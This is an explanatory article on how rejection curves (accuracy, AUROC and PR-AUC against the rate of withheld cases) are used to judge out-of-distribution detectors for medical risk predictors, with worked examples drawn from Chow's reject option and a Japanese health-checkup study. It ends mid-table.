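# Rejection curves for evaluating out-of-distribution detectors

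## What a rejection curve is and where it comes from

A rejection curve is a graph of how a prediction model's performance changes as its users withhold more cases from it. The horizontal axis gives the share of cases withheld, and the vertical axis gives the model's performance on the rest. Engineers drew early versions for machines that could decline to read a badly printed character. Medical researchers now also use the curves to evaluate out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, which score each new case by how much it differs from the training data.

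In *Out-of-distribution Reject Option Method for Dataset Shift Problem in Early Disease Onset*, Tosaki, Uchino and colleagues (2024) trained models on health checkup records from Hirosaki, a city in northern Japan, to predict who would develop diabetes, high blood pressure or abnormal blood fats within a year. The models did worse on people in Wakayama Prefecture. Diet, exercise and measuring instruments differ between regions, but the measurements from the two places overlap a good deal, and many people in Wakayama have records similar to those from Hirosaki. So the researchers used a second model to score how much each Wakayama resident's data differed from the Hirosaki data, and they made no disease prediction for anyone whose score exceeded a threshold.

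The first model here, the predictor, outputs a person's risk of disease. The second, the OOD detector, outputs an OOD score, which is higher the less the person resembles the training data. One output can be high when the other is low. For example, someone with very high blood sugar but otherwise ordinary measurements may have a high risk and a low OOD score.

At any threshold, the test cases without a prediction form the rejected set and the rest form the retained set. The rejection rate is the rejected set's share of all test cases, and coverage is one minus that rate. The baseline is the predictor's performance on all test cases, with none rejected.

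The problem between Hirosaki and Wakayama is an example of dataset shift, a difference in the joint distribution of measurements and outcomes, P(x, y), between the training data and the data the predictor is used on. In medicine, *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* describes it as a mismatch between the individuals in the original study and the population that should benefit from the result. Besides location, shift can also come from institutional practices, data collection procedures and changes in care over time, according to *Out-of-distribution detection for reliable medical AI* (Azizmalayeri, 2026).

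### AUROC, precision and recall

This report uses two performance measures throughout to quantify the damage. Suppose that six people come for a checkup and two of them later develop diabetes. Those two are the positive cases, and their share of the group, one third, is the prevalence. The predictor ranks all six by risk and places the two positives first and third.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of positives above a cut-off on the risk score against the share of negatives above it, for every cut-off. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. The example has 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one positive and one negative. The predictor orders all but one correctly, the exception being that the negative in second place ranks above a positive, so the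 AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, whatever the prevalence.

Precision is the share of flagged people who are positive, and recall is the share of all positive people who are flagged. A doctor who flags the top three people in the example has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1. PR-AUC summarises precision over all levels of recall. Here it means average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each positive in the ranking. In the example, this is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. In a large sample, a random ranking has a PR-AUC roughly equal to the prevalence, so a PR-AUC of 0.3 may be poor in one group and very good in another with lower prevalence.

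The diabetes predictor's score on the first of these measures fell by 0.11 from Hirosaki to Wakayama. Tosaki and colleagues also cite a pancreatic cancer model whose AUROC fell by up to 0.17 at sites other than the one where its training data came from.

### Judging a detector without OOD labels

AUROC has a second use in this field, which causes confusion. Researchers often judge an OOD detector by its detection AUROC, which is the probability that a random OOD case has a higher OOD score than a random in-distribution case. The "positives" are now the OOD cases, whether or not the patient has the disease. The measure is popular because it is easy to obtain for images. A researcher trains a detector on one collection of images, adds images from an unrelated collection to the test set, and so already knows which test images are OOD.

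Out-of-distribution (OOD) cases are harder to identify in a table of blood tests. Living in Wakayama does not make a person OOD, because the two populations overlap so much, and nobody can recognize an OOD case by looking at a row of thirty measurements. Tosaki and colleagues suggest that OOD detection in medicine has progressed slowly partly because human experts cannot easily identify such cases. A method that works well on other data may also not work here. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* reports an earlier investigation by Ulmer and colleagues, who found that uncertainty estimates may be unreliable for detecting OOD cases in medical tables.

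Even with perfect labels, detection AUROC would not show whether rejecting the people a detector flags is useful. A detector might separate two populations perfectly although the predictor works equally well on both, and rejecting the second population would then only deprive people of good predictions. A rejection curve replaces the missing label, whether a person is in-distribution, with one that a follow-up study can supply, such as whether that person developed diabetes. The curve therefore tests the detector by its effect on the predictor, but it requires outcome data from the new population.

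### Chow's reject option

Letting a classifier abstain, called the reject option or selective classification, is a much older practice than OOD detection. In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied how a machine should read characters on cheques and other business documents when the printing had deteriorated. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970, both available in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (IEEE Press, 1977), set out a rule for when to send a character to a human instead.

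Chow's rule uses the probability of each class given the observed pattern v. Let m(v) be the largest of these probabilities. Choosing the most probable class then has a 1 − m(v) chance of error. The rule accepts the pattern when m(v) is at least 1 − t and rejects it otherwise, so t is the largest chance of error tolerated on a single case. If a correct answer has a loss of 0 and an error has a loss of 1, the right t is the loss from a rejection. Chow proved that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate.

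One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes. The first is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and the second evenly over the interval from 0.5 to 2.5, so they overlap between 0.5 and 1. With no rejection, the best classifier assigns the whole overlap to the first class and misclassifies 12.5% of all cases. Rejecting the overlap removes every error, but it also means rejecting 37.5% of all cases, two thirds of which would have been classified correctly.

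The common summary of Chow's theory, that error falls steadily as rejection grows, could refer to either of two error rates. Chow counts errors as a share of all patterns, including rejected ones. Since a rejected pattern never counts as an error, this rate cannot rise as the rejected set expands, and it would fall even if the machine rejected patterns at random. The error rate among retained patterns is more informative, because it falls only if the machine would have misclassified the rejected patterns more often than average.

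Under Chow's rule, the average chance of error among retained cases never rises as more cases are rejected. At threshold t, every retained case has a chance of error of at most t, so the average is at most t as well. Lowering t slightly removes cases whose chance of error is about t, and removing cases at or above the average cannot raise it. Chow expresses the same fact geometrically, with a curve of error against rejection that has slope −t. The curve flattens as rejection grows, so early rejections reduce error the most.

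But the argument requires the true class probabilities, which are unknown in practice. A case with an estimated 5% chance of error may really have a 40% chance, and the rule will then keep it while discarding cases that are less likely to be wrong. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. So the steady fall is guaranteed only when the probabilities are known exactly. It may well also occur with estimated probabilities, but one has to check.

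Chow saw that rejection rates could be used to check assumed probabilities. If the probabilities are exact, the error rate follows from the rejection rates alone, through the integral E(t) = −∫ s dR(s) taken from 0 to t, where R(s) is the rejection rate at threshold s. An engineer can therefore compute the curve that the assumed probabilities imply without knowing which answers were wrong, then compare it with the curve observed on labelled data. A gap between the two suggests that the assumptions are wrong.

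### Accuracy-rejection and risk-coverage curves

Chow's 1970 paper mentions other engineers who compared recognition methods by their error-reject curves. The version closest to current practice came from later work on gene-expression data. In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) wanted to know whether the classifier that is best without rejection is still best with it. They defined the accuracy-rejection curve as a classifier's accuracy as a function of its rejection rate. The curve starts at (0, a), where a is the accuracy on all cases, and ends by convention at (1, 1), because accuracy is undefined when every case is rejected.

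They sorted pairs of curves by how the gap between them changes as rejection increases. The curves may cross, so that the classifier that is worse at low rejection becomes better at high rejection. They may start together and diverge, or they may stay evenly spaced. The ordinary comparison, with every case classified, is enough for a user only when the curves are evenly spaced.

The other two patterns appeared readily in experiments. In one, Nadeem and colleagues trained five classifiers on 50 synthetic examples, tested them on 10,000 more, and averaged the curves over 100 repetitions. With no rejection, a support vector machine with a radial kernel (a method that can draw curved boundaries between classes) was right about 87% of the time, and a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) 85%. At a rejection rate of 50%, the random forest was more accurate. On the same plot, a linear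 support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis, both of which draw straight boundaries, were almost equally accurate with no rejection. The support vector machine was more accurate from about 3% to 45% rejection, and discriminant analysis was more accurate after that.

Which classifier is better depends on the required rejection rate or accuracy. A hospital that can refer 20% of its patients to a specialist compares the curves at a 20% rejection rate and chooses the classifier with the highest accuracy there. If the hospital must instead reach 95% accuracy, it chooses the classifier that does so with the fewest rejections.

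Many machine-learning papers plot the same information as a risk-coverage curve. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) defines coverage as the probability that the system accepts a case and selective risk as the expected loss on the accepted cases. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, selective risk is one minus the accuracy on the accepted cases. A risk-coverage curve is then an accuracy-rejection curve with both axes reversed, and risk should fall as coverage shrinks.

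Franc and colleagues also extend Chow's result to any fixed classifier, even a mediocre one. For each input x, let r(x) be the classifier's expected loss under the true probabilities of the outcomes. The best policy at any coverage is to reject the inputs with the highest r(x), choosing at random among ties if necessary. To be optimal, a score must rank inputs in the same order as r(x), but it need not equal r(x).

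### When the score comes from an OOD detector

An OOD score won't necessarily put cases in that order. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes two grounds for abstaining. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot recover the right relation between measurements and outcome, either because the classes overlap or because the model is too simple. Novelty rejection applies when a case is too unlike anything in the training data. Chow's smudged characters are ambiguous, and so is a person whose blood sugar is just below the diabetic range. More data from Hirosaki would not settle that person's outcome, yet the person may be entirely typical of Hirosaki, in which case an OOD detector correctly gives them a low score.

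Novelty rejection usually uses a filter that runs before the predictor and shares no information with it. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that such a filter works with any predictor and can be added to a system already in use. In *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring*, Van der Plas, Meert and Davis built one for sleep recordings from an anomaly score that marks observations far from the training set. However, because such a filter cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes, it often rejects less well.

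How much this matters is a question of simple accounting. Let a be the accuracy on all test cases and r the rejection rate. Then

a = (1 − r) × (accuracy on the retained set) + r × (accuracy on the rejected set).

Rejecting inputs raises accuracy above the baseline exactly when the predictor's accuracy on those inputs is below the baseline. Suppose the predictor is right about 80 people out of 100, and the ten with the highest OOD scores have extreme blood sugar, which is rare in the training data but easy to classify. The predictor is right about all ten, so rejecting them leaves 70 correct answers out of 90. Accuracy drops from 80% to 78%, even though the detector correctly gave the highest scores to people unlike most of those in the training data.

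So no theorem guarantees that the curve will rise. Chow's guarantee applies to a score built from the true chance of error, but an OOD score measures something else, which may or may not correlate with error in a given population. An OOD score also depends heavily on who happened to be in the training data, a drawback that *Multinomial Classification Certainty* raises against outlier detection generally. A detector that uses only the measurements x cannot detect dataset shift in which the risk for a given x changes. If people in Wakayama have a different risk from people in Hirosaki with the same measurements, their OOD scores will be just as low. The older theory is even less help when AUROC is on the vertical axis, because it deals with average loss per case, whereas AUROC is a property of pairs of cases.

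The curve is worth drawing because a rise is not guaranteed, so a rise is a finding about this detector, this predictor and this population. Tosaki and colleagues combined the existing pieces. They ordered cases by OOD score, put AUROC or PR-AUC on the vertical axis, and measured how consistently performance rose with rejection using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that compares the number of pairs of points on the curve that go up with the number that go down. Their preprint appeared in 2024, and *Scientific Reports* published the article in June 2025. The evaluation was new, but their description of the work as the first application of OOD detection to actual health data is too strong. The system in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, from 2021, already made no prediction for patients who fell outside its training distribution.

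## How to build the curve, step by step

To build a rejection curve, you need a trained predictor, a trained OOD detector and a test set with known outcomes. A short program can then produce the curve in six steps.

1. Freeze the predictor and the detector. Choose the performance measure now, along with the cut-off on predicted risk if the measure is accuracy.
2. Score every test case with both models, so that each case has a predicted risk and an OOD score.
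3. Sort the cases by OOD score, highest first.
4. Remove cases from the top of the list. After k removals from n cases, the rejection rate is k/n.
5. Recompute the measure on the retained set, using the original predicted risks.
6. Plot the result against the rejection rate, starting from the baseline at zero, and go back to step 4 until the curve reaches the highest rate of interest.

Freezing the detector comes first because if an analyst tunes it until the test curve rises, the rise partly reflects the tuning. Albzour and Lam (2026) kept tuning and testing separate when they classified images of cervical cells in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*. In each round of cross-validation, they set aside 15% of the training portion to adjust the model's confidence values, and they computed every result on images not used for training or adjustment.

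Steps 4 and 5 take little compute because the detector is separate from the classifier, so sorting the OOD scores once gives every rejection rate. Some classifiers instead have a built-in reject option. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015) point out in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* that these need retraining for each new rejection rate, which can make it impractical to get enough points for a curve.

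The sort order depends on whether a high score marks a case as unfamiliar or familiar, so this needs checking before sorting. Among the five detectors that Tosaki and colleagues compared, the printed formulas for two run in opposite directions. The energy score is higher for unfamiliar cases, but the formula for a related score called GEM gives its highest values to cases close to the training data. Anyone who implements GEM from that formula has to reverse its sign before sorting, or the program will reject the most familiar people and keep the least familiar.

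### A ten-case example

The ten people below are invented. A positive label means that the person developed the disease.

| Name | Predicted risk | Label | OOD score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | positive | 0.10 |
| B | 0.85 | negative | 0.90 |
| C | 0.80 | positive | 0.20 |
| D | 0.70 | positive | 0.60 |
| E | 0.60 | negative | 0.30 |
| F | 0.45 | negative | 0.80 |
| G | 0.40 | positive | 0.50 |
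| H | 0.30 | negative | 0.40 |
| I | 0.20 | negative | 0.70 |
| J | 0.10 | negative | 0.05 |

B has the highest OOD score, so it is rejected first, followed by F, I and D. The AUROC at each step is again the share of positive-negative pairs that the predictor orders correctly. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, count only the pairs in which both people are retained.

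With nobody rejected, the four positives and six negatives form 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. A has a higher risk than all six negatives, C and D each have a higher risk than five, and G has a higher risk than three. That makes 19 correct pairs out of 24, or 0.792. Each sum in the next table adds the correct pairs for A, C, D and G in that order, except the last, which omits D because it is rejected at that step.

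| Rejection rate | Newly rejected | All pairs | Correct pairs | AUROC | Average precision | Accuracy at a 0.5 cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | nobody | 4 × 6 = 24 | 6 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 19 | 0.792 | 0.747 | 0.700 |
| 10% | B | 4 × 5 = 20 | 5 + 5 + 5 + 3 = 18 | 0.900 | 0.917 | 0.778 |
| 20% | F | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 3 = 15 | 0.938 | 0.950 | 0.750 |
| 30% | I | 4 × 3 = 12 | 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 11 | 0.917 | 0.950 | 0.714 |
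| 40% | D | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | 0.889 | 0.917 | 0.667 |

Rejecting B raises the AUROC a lot. B stayed healthy but has a higher predicted risk than three of the four people who fell ill, so B accounts for three of the five wrongly ordered pairs. From 20% rejection onwards, only one wrong pair remains, in which E is ranked above G. The AUROC then falls because rejecting I and D removes only correctly ordered pairs, which makes the one wrong pair a larger share of the remaining pairs.

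With the same rejections, AUROC peaks at a 20% rejection rate, average precision at both 20% and 30%, and accuracy at 10%. Kendall's tau between rejection rate and AUROC is only 0.2 over these five points, even though every rejection rate above zero beats the baseline. The next section explains why the measures peak at different rates.

In pseudocode, with list positions counted from zero, the procedure is:

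```
risk  = predictor(test cases)
ood   = detector(test cases)        # higher = less like the training data
order = test cases sorted by ood, highest first
n     = number of test cases
k_max = (40 * n) // 100             # whole-number division

for k = 0 to k_max:
    if k > 0 and ood[order[k-1]] == ood[order[k]]:
        continue                    # the threshold would split a tie
    keep = order[k:]                # everyone after the first k
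    if keep contains both classes:
        value = AUROC(label[keep], risk[keep])
    else:
        value = missing
    add the point (k / n, value)

plot the points
draw a horizontal line at the value for k = 0
```

For accuracy, you can use the Python library *reject*, whose Ecosyste.ms listing includes code that plots accuracy on the retained cases against rejection. The listing's examples don't cover AUROC, but the loop above is enough for that.

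### Choosing the grid of rejection rates

The finest possible grid removes one case at a time. *CUSP* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in systems of several cooperating models, uses this grid for its accuracy-rejection curves. The grid includes every retained set that the detector can produce, but the resulting line is jagged. A coarser grid, such as one point every 5%, gives a curve that is easier to read and to average with others, but it can miss a sudden change. With points only at 0% and 40%, the example would show AUROC rising from 0.792 to 0.889 and miss the higher value in between.

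A grid can also be too fine for the data. Nadeem and colleagues used steps of 0.2%, or 20 cases, in their synthetic test sets of 10,000. In a test set of 312 people, each person is 0.32% of the total, so steps of 0.2% up to a rejection rate of 40% would give 201 points but only 125 different retained sets. The repeated points add no information and create ties that affect a rank correlation computed from the curve.

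When a rejection rate on the grid does not correspond to a whole number of cases, the program has to round. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of software that turns sentences into graphs of their meaning, rounds the number of rejected cases down. A nominal 5% of 312 people is then 15 people, or 4.8%, and the point belongs at 4.8% on the horizontal axis. Looping over whole numbers of cases, as the pseudocode does, is safest because 0.29 × 100 is slightly below 29 in floating-point arithmetic, so rounding down gives 28.

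Tosaki and colleagues describe the procedure as gradually lowering a threshold on the OOD score, which is how the system would work in use. Lowering the threshold past one case at a time gives the same curve as the sorted list, but lowering it in equal steps can space the points unevenly. If a few people have enormous scores and everyone else's are close together, the first several steps reject almost nobody and the next one rejects half the test set. A grid defined by rejection rates avoids this.

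### Tied OOD scores

Some detectors give the same score to many people. If B and D both had a score of 0.90 in the example, a rejection rate of 10% would require rejecting one of them. Rejecting B would give an AUROC of 0.900, and rejecting D would give 0.778, which is below the baseline.

One solution is to treat the tied cases as a block and plot no point inside it. The curve then goes straight from 0% to 20%, where B and D have both been rejected and the AUROC is 0.867. Each plotted point corresponds to a threshold that a clinic could set, which is the main argument for this option and the reason the pseudocode uses it. However, a large block leaves a long gap in the curve.

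The alternative is to break ties at random, repeat this many times and average the results, which gives 0.839 at 10%. This fills the gap and lets us compare detectors at exactly the same rate. Ties can also be broken at random in practice, as Franc and colleagues allow, but a hospital may be reluctant to let chance decide which of two patients with equal scores gets a prediction.

Leaving tied cases in file order is a mistake, because that order can carry information about the outcome into the curve. Many sorting routines keep file order by default, and medical files often put the people who fell ill next to each other. In the example, a file with negatives first would produce the overly favorable 0.900.

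### How far to extend the curve

Tosaki and colleagues stop at a rejection rate of 40%. Nadeem and colleagues continue to 100% and leave open what maximum would be acceptable in practice. *Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets with real distribution shifts, sets a much stricter target of rejecting no more than 5% of the input.

A short curve keeps the focus on rejection rates that someone might use, since few clinics would want a model that declines to assess most of their patients. Results at high rejection rates also depend on very few cases. The Wakayama data contain only 12 new cases of diabetes among the 312 people with a diabetes label, so rejecting 40% of those people at random would leave about seven cases.

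On the other hand, a short curve can hide a later fall. In *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained models on retinal images from the United States to detect diabetic eye disease, then tested them on images from India. They referred the cases with the most uncertain predictions to a clinician. For one standard image network, AUROC was 0.94 with no referrals, 0.91 at a referral rate of 50% and 0.82 at 70%, with a steep drop at around 60%. A plot that ended at 50% would show only the mild decline. The study ranked cases by the predictor's uncertainty rather than by an OOD score, but an OOD score can fail late in the same way.

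Stopping the curve early can also mislead in the other direction. The ten-case curve appears to be falling when it stops at 40%, but the next person rejected is G, the positive with the lowest predicted risk, and the AUROC then rises to 1.000. A sensible compromise is to set the highest usable rejection rate in advance, based on how many cases staff could handle without the model, and to plot the curve past that rate with the limit marked.

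### What happens near 100% rejection

The convention of ending accuracy curves at (1, 1) is still in use, for example in *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark of how predictable language models' errors are. The usual reason is that a system that makes no predictions makes no errors. The convention also gives all accuracy curves the same end point, and it does little harm when the last few retained cases are correct.

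The point at 100% rejection is still invented. If the predictor were wrong about the last remaining person, accuracy would jump from 0 to 1 there. *CUSP* therefore stops the curve with one case left. Albzour and Lam likewise start their curve, which runs in the opposite direction, from a single retained case.

AUROC becomes undefined earlier. It compares positives with negatives, so it can't be calculated once either class is gone, however many people remain. In the example, rejection from 50% onwards removes G, H, E, C and A in turn. AUROC stays at 1.000 up to 80%, when A and J are left. At 90% only J remains, so there are no positive-negative pairs to count. Accuracy is still defined at that point. J is negative, has a predicted risk of 0.10 and is correctly classified.

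In a real test set, AUROC becomes undefined when the last member of the rarer class is rejected. With 12 positives among 312 people and a random order, that happens at a rejection rate of about 93% on average. It can happen much sooner if the detector gives high scores to people who are about to fall ill. Unlike accuracy, AUROC can't sensibly be given a value by convention here, because a value of 1 would add a rise that isn't in the data and 0.5 would add a fall. The program should record a missing value and end the line.

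Average precision is undefined without positives, and without negatives it is 1 for any predictor, because every flagged person is then a true positive. The pseudocode's check that both classes are present is therefore worth keeping for average precision too.

### Averaging over cross-validation folds

In cross-validation, the analyst divides the data into parts called folds, holds out each fold in turn and trains on the others. Five folds give five predictors, five detectors and five small test sets. There are two ways to turn them into one curve.

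The first is to draw a curve for each fold and average the heights at each rejection rate. Tosaki and colleagues did this for their tests within Hirosaki and showed the standard deviation alongside the mean. For their real gene-expression data, Nadeem and colleagues averaged 100 curves from ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. Each curve compares only people scored by the same pair of models, and the spread shows whether the improvement occurs in most folds or comes from one of them. However, a fold with few positives gives an erratic curve and may lose its last positive before the others do. From that rate onwards the mean covers fewer folds, and it can jump because of the missing fold.

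The second is to pool the test cases of all folds and draw a single curve. Pooling bases each point on more positives, but it assumes that scores from different models are comparable. If one fold's detector gives slightly higher scores to all cases, pooling rejects that fold's cases first, regardless of which cases they are. Pooled AUROC also compares positives scored by one predictor with negatives scored by another. Replacing each OOD score with its rank within its fold fixes the first problem but not the second.

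Averaging is therefore the better default for AUROC when each fold has enough positives. For accuracy, the choice between averaging and pooling matters less, and reporting both can be useful. Albzour and Lam found that their combination of two image models made no errors on the most confident 72.8% of the pooled predictions, compared with 18.3% for a single model. The combination also had a lower area under the curve of error against coverage in each of the five folds.

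None of this arises when an analyst tests one finished predictor and one finished detector in a new place, because there is only one test set and one curve. The analyst could apply all five Hirosaki models to the same people in Wakayama, but the spread of the five curves would reflect differences in training, not how much the result depends on which people happened to be in the test set.

### The line for random rejection

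A rising curve is easier to judge next to the curve of a useless detector, which rejects people at random. For accuracy, the expected curve of such a detector is a horizontal line at the baseline, because random rejection removes correct and incorrect answers in proportion on average. The curve from a single random order will vary above and below this line, and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) describes the curve for random scores as nearly flat.

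The same holds for AUROC as long as both classes remain, because each correct pair is as likely to be kept as each incorrect one. In the example, any one of the ten people can be removed. Removing A gives the lowest AUROC, 0.722, and removing B gives the highest, 0.900. The average of the ten values is 0.792, exactly the baseline.

Average precision is only approximately flat under random rejection. Its average over the same ten removals is 0.750, slightly above the baseline of 0.747, because average precision tends to be higher in very small sets. When there are few positives, it is better to simulate the random line by shuffling the OOD scores and rebuilding the curve many times, then averaging the results. The same shuffles also provide a band for judging whether a rise could be due to chance, as a later section explains.

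The line for random rejection is not flat in every published plot, because some authors, like Chow, never count a rejected case as an error. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) follows this convention because it assumes that an expert will answer the rejected cases correctly. Random rejection then makes the error fall in a straight line. In the example, randomly rejecting 40% of cases would raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.82 under this convention. A reader should check which convention a plot uses before taking a rising curve as evidence for the detector.

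A detector can also do worse than random rejection, although *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (2022) calls random uncertainty estimates the worst possible because they carry no information. This can happen when the score points the wrong way, as in the earlier example of people with extreme blood sugar. At a rejection rate of 40%, the ten-case detector does worse than random if the measure is accuracy, with 0.667 against a baseline of 0.700.

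### The best-possible line

A second reference line shows the best result any detector could achieve with this predictor on this test set. For accuracy, the ideal detector described by Condessa and colleagues rejects exactly the cases that the predictor gets wrong. If a is the baseline accuracy and r is the rejection rate, the best possible accuracy is a/(1 − r) until r reaches 1 − a, when all the errors have been rejected, and 1 after that.

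The predictor in the example is wrong about B, E and G, so the best possible accuracies are 0.778 at a rejection rate of 10%, 0.875 at 20%, and 1 from 30% onwards. The detector matches the best possible accuracy at 10% by rejecting B. It then rejects F, I and D, which the predictor classified correctly, so the accuracy falls below the best possible values.

The same method works for any measure that is an average of one value per case. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark on reports about faulty medical devices, scores each report by the overlap between its predicted and true sets of labels. It builds the best-possible line by rejecting the reports with the least overlap first.

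AUROC has no such value for each person, because a person's contribution depends on who else remains. In the example, F's only wrongly ordered pair is with G, so rejecting F helps while G remains. If G is rejected first, all of F's remaining pairs are correct and rejecting F no longer helps. We therefore cannot sort people once by how much they lower AUROC and reject them in that order.

With ten people, a computer can try every possible set of rejections. The best single rejection is B, which gives an AUROC of 0.900. For two rejections there are 45 possible choices, and the best is B and G, which gives 1.000, compared with 0.938 for the detector's choice of B and F. But there are more than 10^42 ways to reject 31 people out of 312, which is too many to try. A faster method is to reject whichever person raises the AUROC most at each step, although this sometimes misses the best set. Some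 detector could achieve the resulting curve, but another might exceed it.

To keep the search manageable, Pugnana and Ruggieri considered only rules that reject one continuous band of predicted risks, for example all cases between 0.4 and 0.6. They tried every such band that left enough cases and used the true labels to pick the one with the highest AUROC. On nine datasets, their own method for choosing a band without test labels came within 0.02 of that AUROC.

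This optimum is the maximum for band rules only, so an OOD detector can exceed it. In the ten-case example, the best band containing at most two people consists of B alone and gives an AUROC of 0.900. The detector reaches 0.938 within the same limit by rejecting B and F, who are not neighbours in predicted risk. An AUROC-rejection plot should always include the random line. It should include an optimum found by limited search only if a label states which rules were searched.

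### The test set

Every test case needs a true label, including the cases that the detector will reject first, because those cases are part of the baseline that later points are compared with. In ordinary use, a person who receives no prediction may also receive no follow-up, so their true label may never be recorded. The evaluation therefore has to use past records, or a trial period in which both models run but reject nobody.

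Missing labels can distort the curve in ways that the plot doesn't show. Tosaki and colleagues excluded records that lacked the information needed to tell whether a disease had developed. Their summary table covers 1,531 records from Wakayama, but only 312 have a diabetes label. If people without a label tend to have unusual measurements, the test set lacks many of the cases that the detector is meant to find. A threshold that rejects 30% of the labelled people might then reject a much larger share of everyone who comes for a checkup. Because the detector doesn't need outcome labels, an analyst can at least compare the OOD scores of labelled and unlabelled people.

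The test set should also contain familiar and unfamiliar cases in the proportions expected in deployment, because these proportions change the curve even when the predictor and detector stay the same. Suppose that a predictor is right about 90% of familiar people and 60% of unfamiliar people, and that a detector gives every unfamiliar person a higher score than every familiar one. If 10% of the test set is unfamiliar, accuracy starts at 87%, reaches 90% at a rejection rate of 10% and stays there. If half is unfamiliar, accuracy starts at 75% and reaches only 85% at a rejection rate of 40%. If everyone is unfamiliar, the curve is flat at 60% unless the detector also gives higher scores to the people who are harder to classify.

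A researcher who builds a test set from equal numbers of people from two hospitals therefore partly determines the curve's shape. Such a set can show whether a detector works at all, but not how much a particular clinic would gain from it. The best test set for measuring that gain is an unselected series of people from the clinic itself. Tosaki and colleagues tested only on Wakayama, but expect the method to suit other regions with a similar mixture of familiar and unfamiliar groups.

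The share of positives also has to be realistic, especially for average precision, which depends directly on prevalence. Of the 917 cervical cell images that Albzour and Lam used, 675 are abnormal, whereas the great majority of slides in a screening programme are negative. The same two models could produce a very different curve in such a programme.

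## How AUROC and PR-AUC change when cases are removed

In the ten-case example, accuracy peaked at a lower rejection rate than AUROC and average precision did. A short calculation shows how removing the same person affects these measures differently.

### Which removals raise AUROC

For each positive, compute the share of negatives with a lower predicted risk, counting ties as half. AUROC is the average of these shares. Removing a positive takes one number out of the average, and the average rises exactly when that number was below it. If the current AUROC is A, the removed positive's share is s and there are P positives, the new AUROC is

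A + (A − s)/(P − 1).

AUROC is also the average, over the negatives, of the share of positives with a higher predicted risk than that negative. If AUROC is A, removing one of N negatives whose share is q changes it to A + (A − q)/(N − 1). The removal therefore raises AUROC exactly when q is below A.

In the example, B is a negative with one of the four positives ranked above it, so its share is 0.25, far below the baseline AUROC of 0.792. Removing B raises AUROC by (0.792 − 0.25)/5, or 0.108, to 0.900. With B and F both removed, AUROC is 0.938. The detector then rejects I, a negative ranked below all four positives. I's share is 1, so AUROC falls to 0.917. D is a positive ranked above all three remaining negatives, so its share is also 1, and removing it lowers AUROC to 0.889.

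Removing case I doesn't change average precision, which depends only on the positives and the cases ranked above them, because I ranks below every positive. Accuracy peaks earlier because of case F, a negative with a predicted risk of 0.45. F is on the correct side of the 0.5 cut-off, so rejecting it removes a correct answer. But rejecting F also raises AUROC and average precision, because F ranks above G, a positive.

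The same rule applies when a batch of cases is rejected: AUROC rises exactly when the predictor had ordered a smaller share of the lost pairs correctly than of all pairs. In the example, going from 0% to 40% rejection loses 15 pairs, of which 11 were ordered correctly. That share, 0.733, is below the baseline AUROC of 0.792, so AUROC rises. The lost pairs include those between a rejected person and a retained one, so we can't tell whether rejection raised AUROC from the predictor's AUROC within the rejected set alone. We can tell whether rejection raised accuracy by comparing accuracy within that set to the baseline.

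A clinic must decide whom to reject before it knows the outcomes, so it can't apply the rule directly. Pugnana and Ruggieri looked for risk levels at which removing a person raises AUROC whether that person turns out to be positive or negative. Their Proposition 1 shows that removing a positive raises AUROC if the number of people with predicted risk no higher than that person's, including that person, is at most A × N. The exact rule counts only the negatives among them, so the proposition's condition is stricter than necessary. The exact condition appears partway through their proof, before they drop a term to simplify it.

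Proposition 2 guarantees that removing a negative raises AUROC if the share of positives above it is at most A − 1/P. In the ten-case example, that limit is 0.542. E and F each have a share of 0.75, so the proposition doesn't cover them, although removing either one would raise AUROC from 0.792 to 0.800. With thousands of positives, the 1/P margin hardly matters, but the extra strictness of Proposition 1 can persist in large samples, especially if positives are common.

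The two conditions define a band of predicted risks where the two classes overlap. Under the exact rule, a risk level is in the band if the share of negatives below it and the share of positives above it are both less than A. The band may be far from a risk of 0.5.

### Why a rule that helps accuracy can harm ranking

The position of that band mattered a great deal in Pugnana and Ruggieri's experiments. They used nine datasets, six about credit, one about income and two of images, and averaged each result over 1,000 random bootstrap resamples of the test set. The ordinary confidence rule rejects the cases whose predicted risk is closest to 0.5. Their method, AUCROSS, estimates the band from the training data and rejects cases around its middle until it reaches the target coverage.

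The GiveMe dataset records whether borrowers got into financial distress within two years, and 6.7% of them did. The table shows the mean results on its 37,500 test cases.

| Target coverage | AUROC, confidence rule | Accuracy, confidence rule | Retained prevalence, confidence rule | AUROC, AUCROSS | Accuracy, AUCROSS | Retained prevalence, AUCROSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
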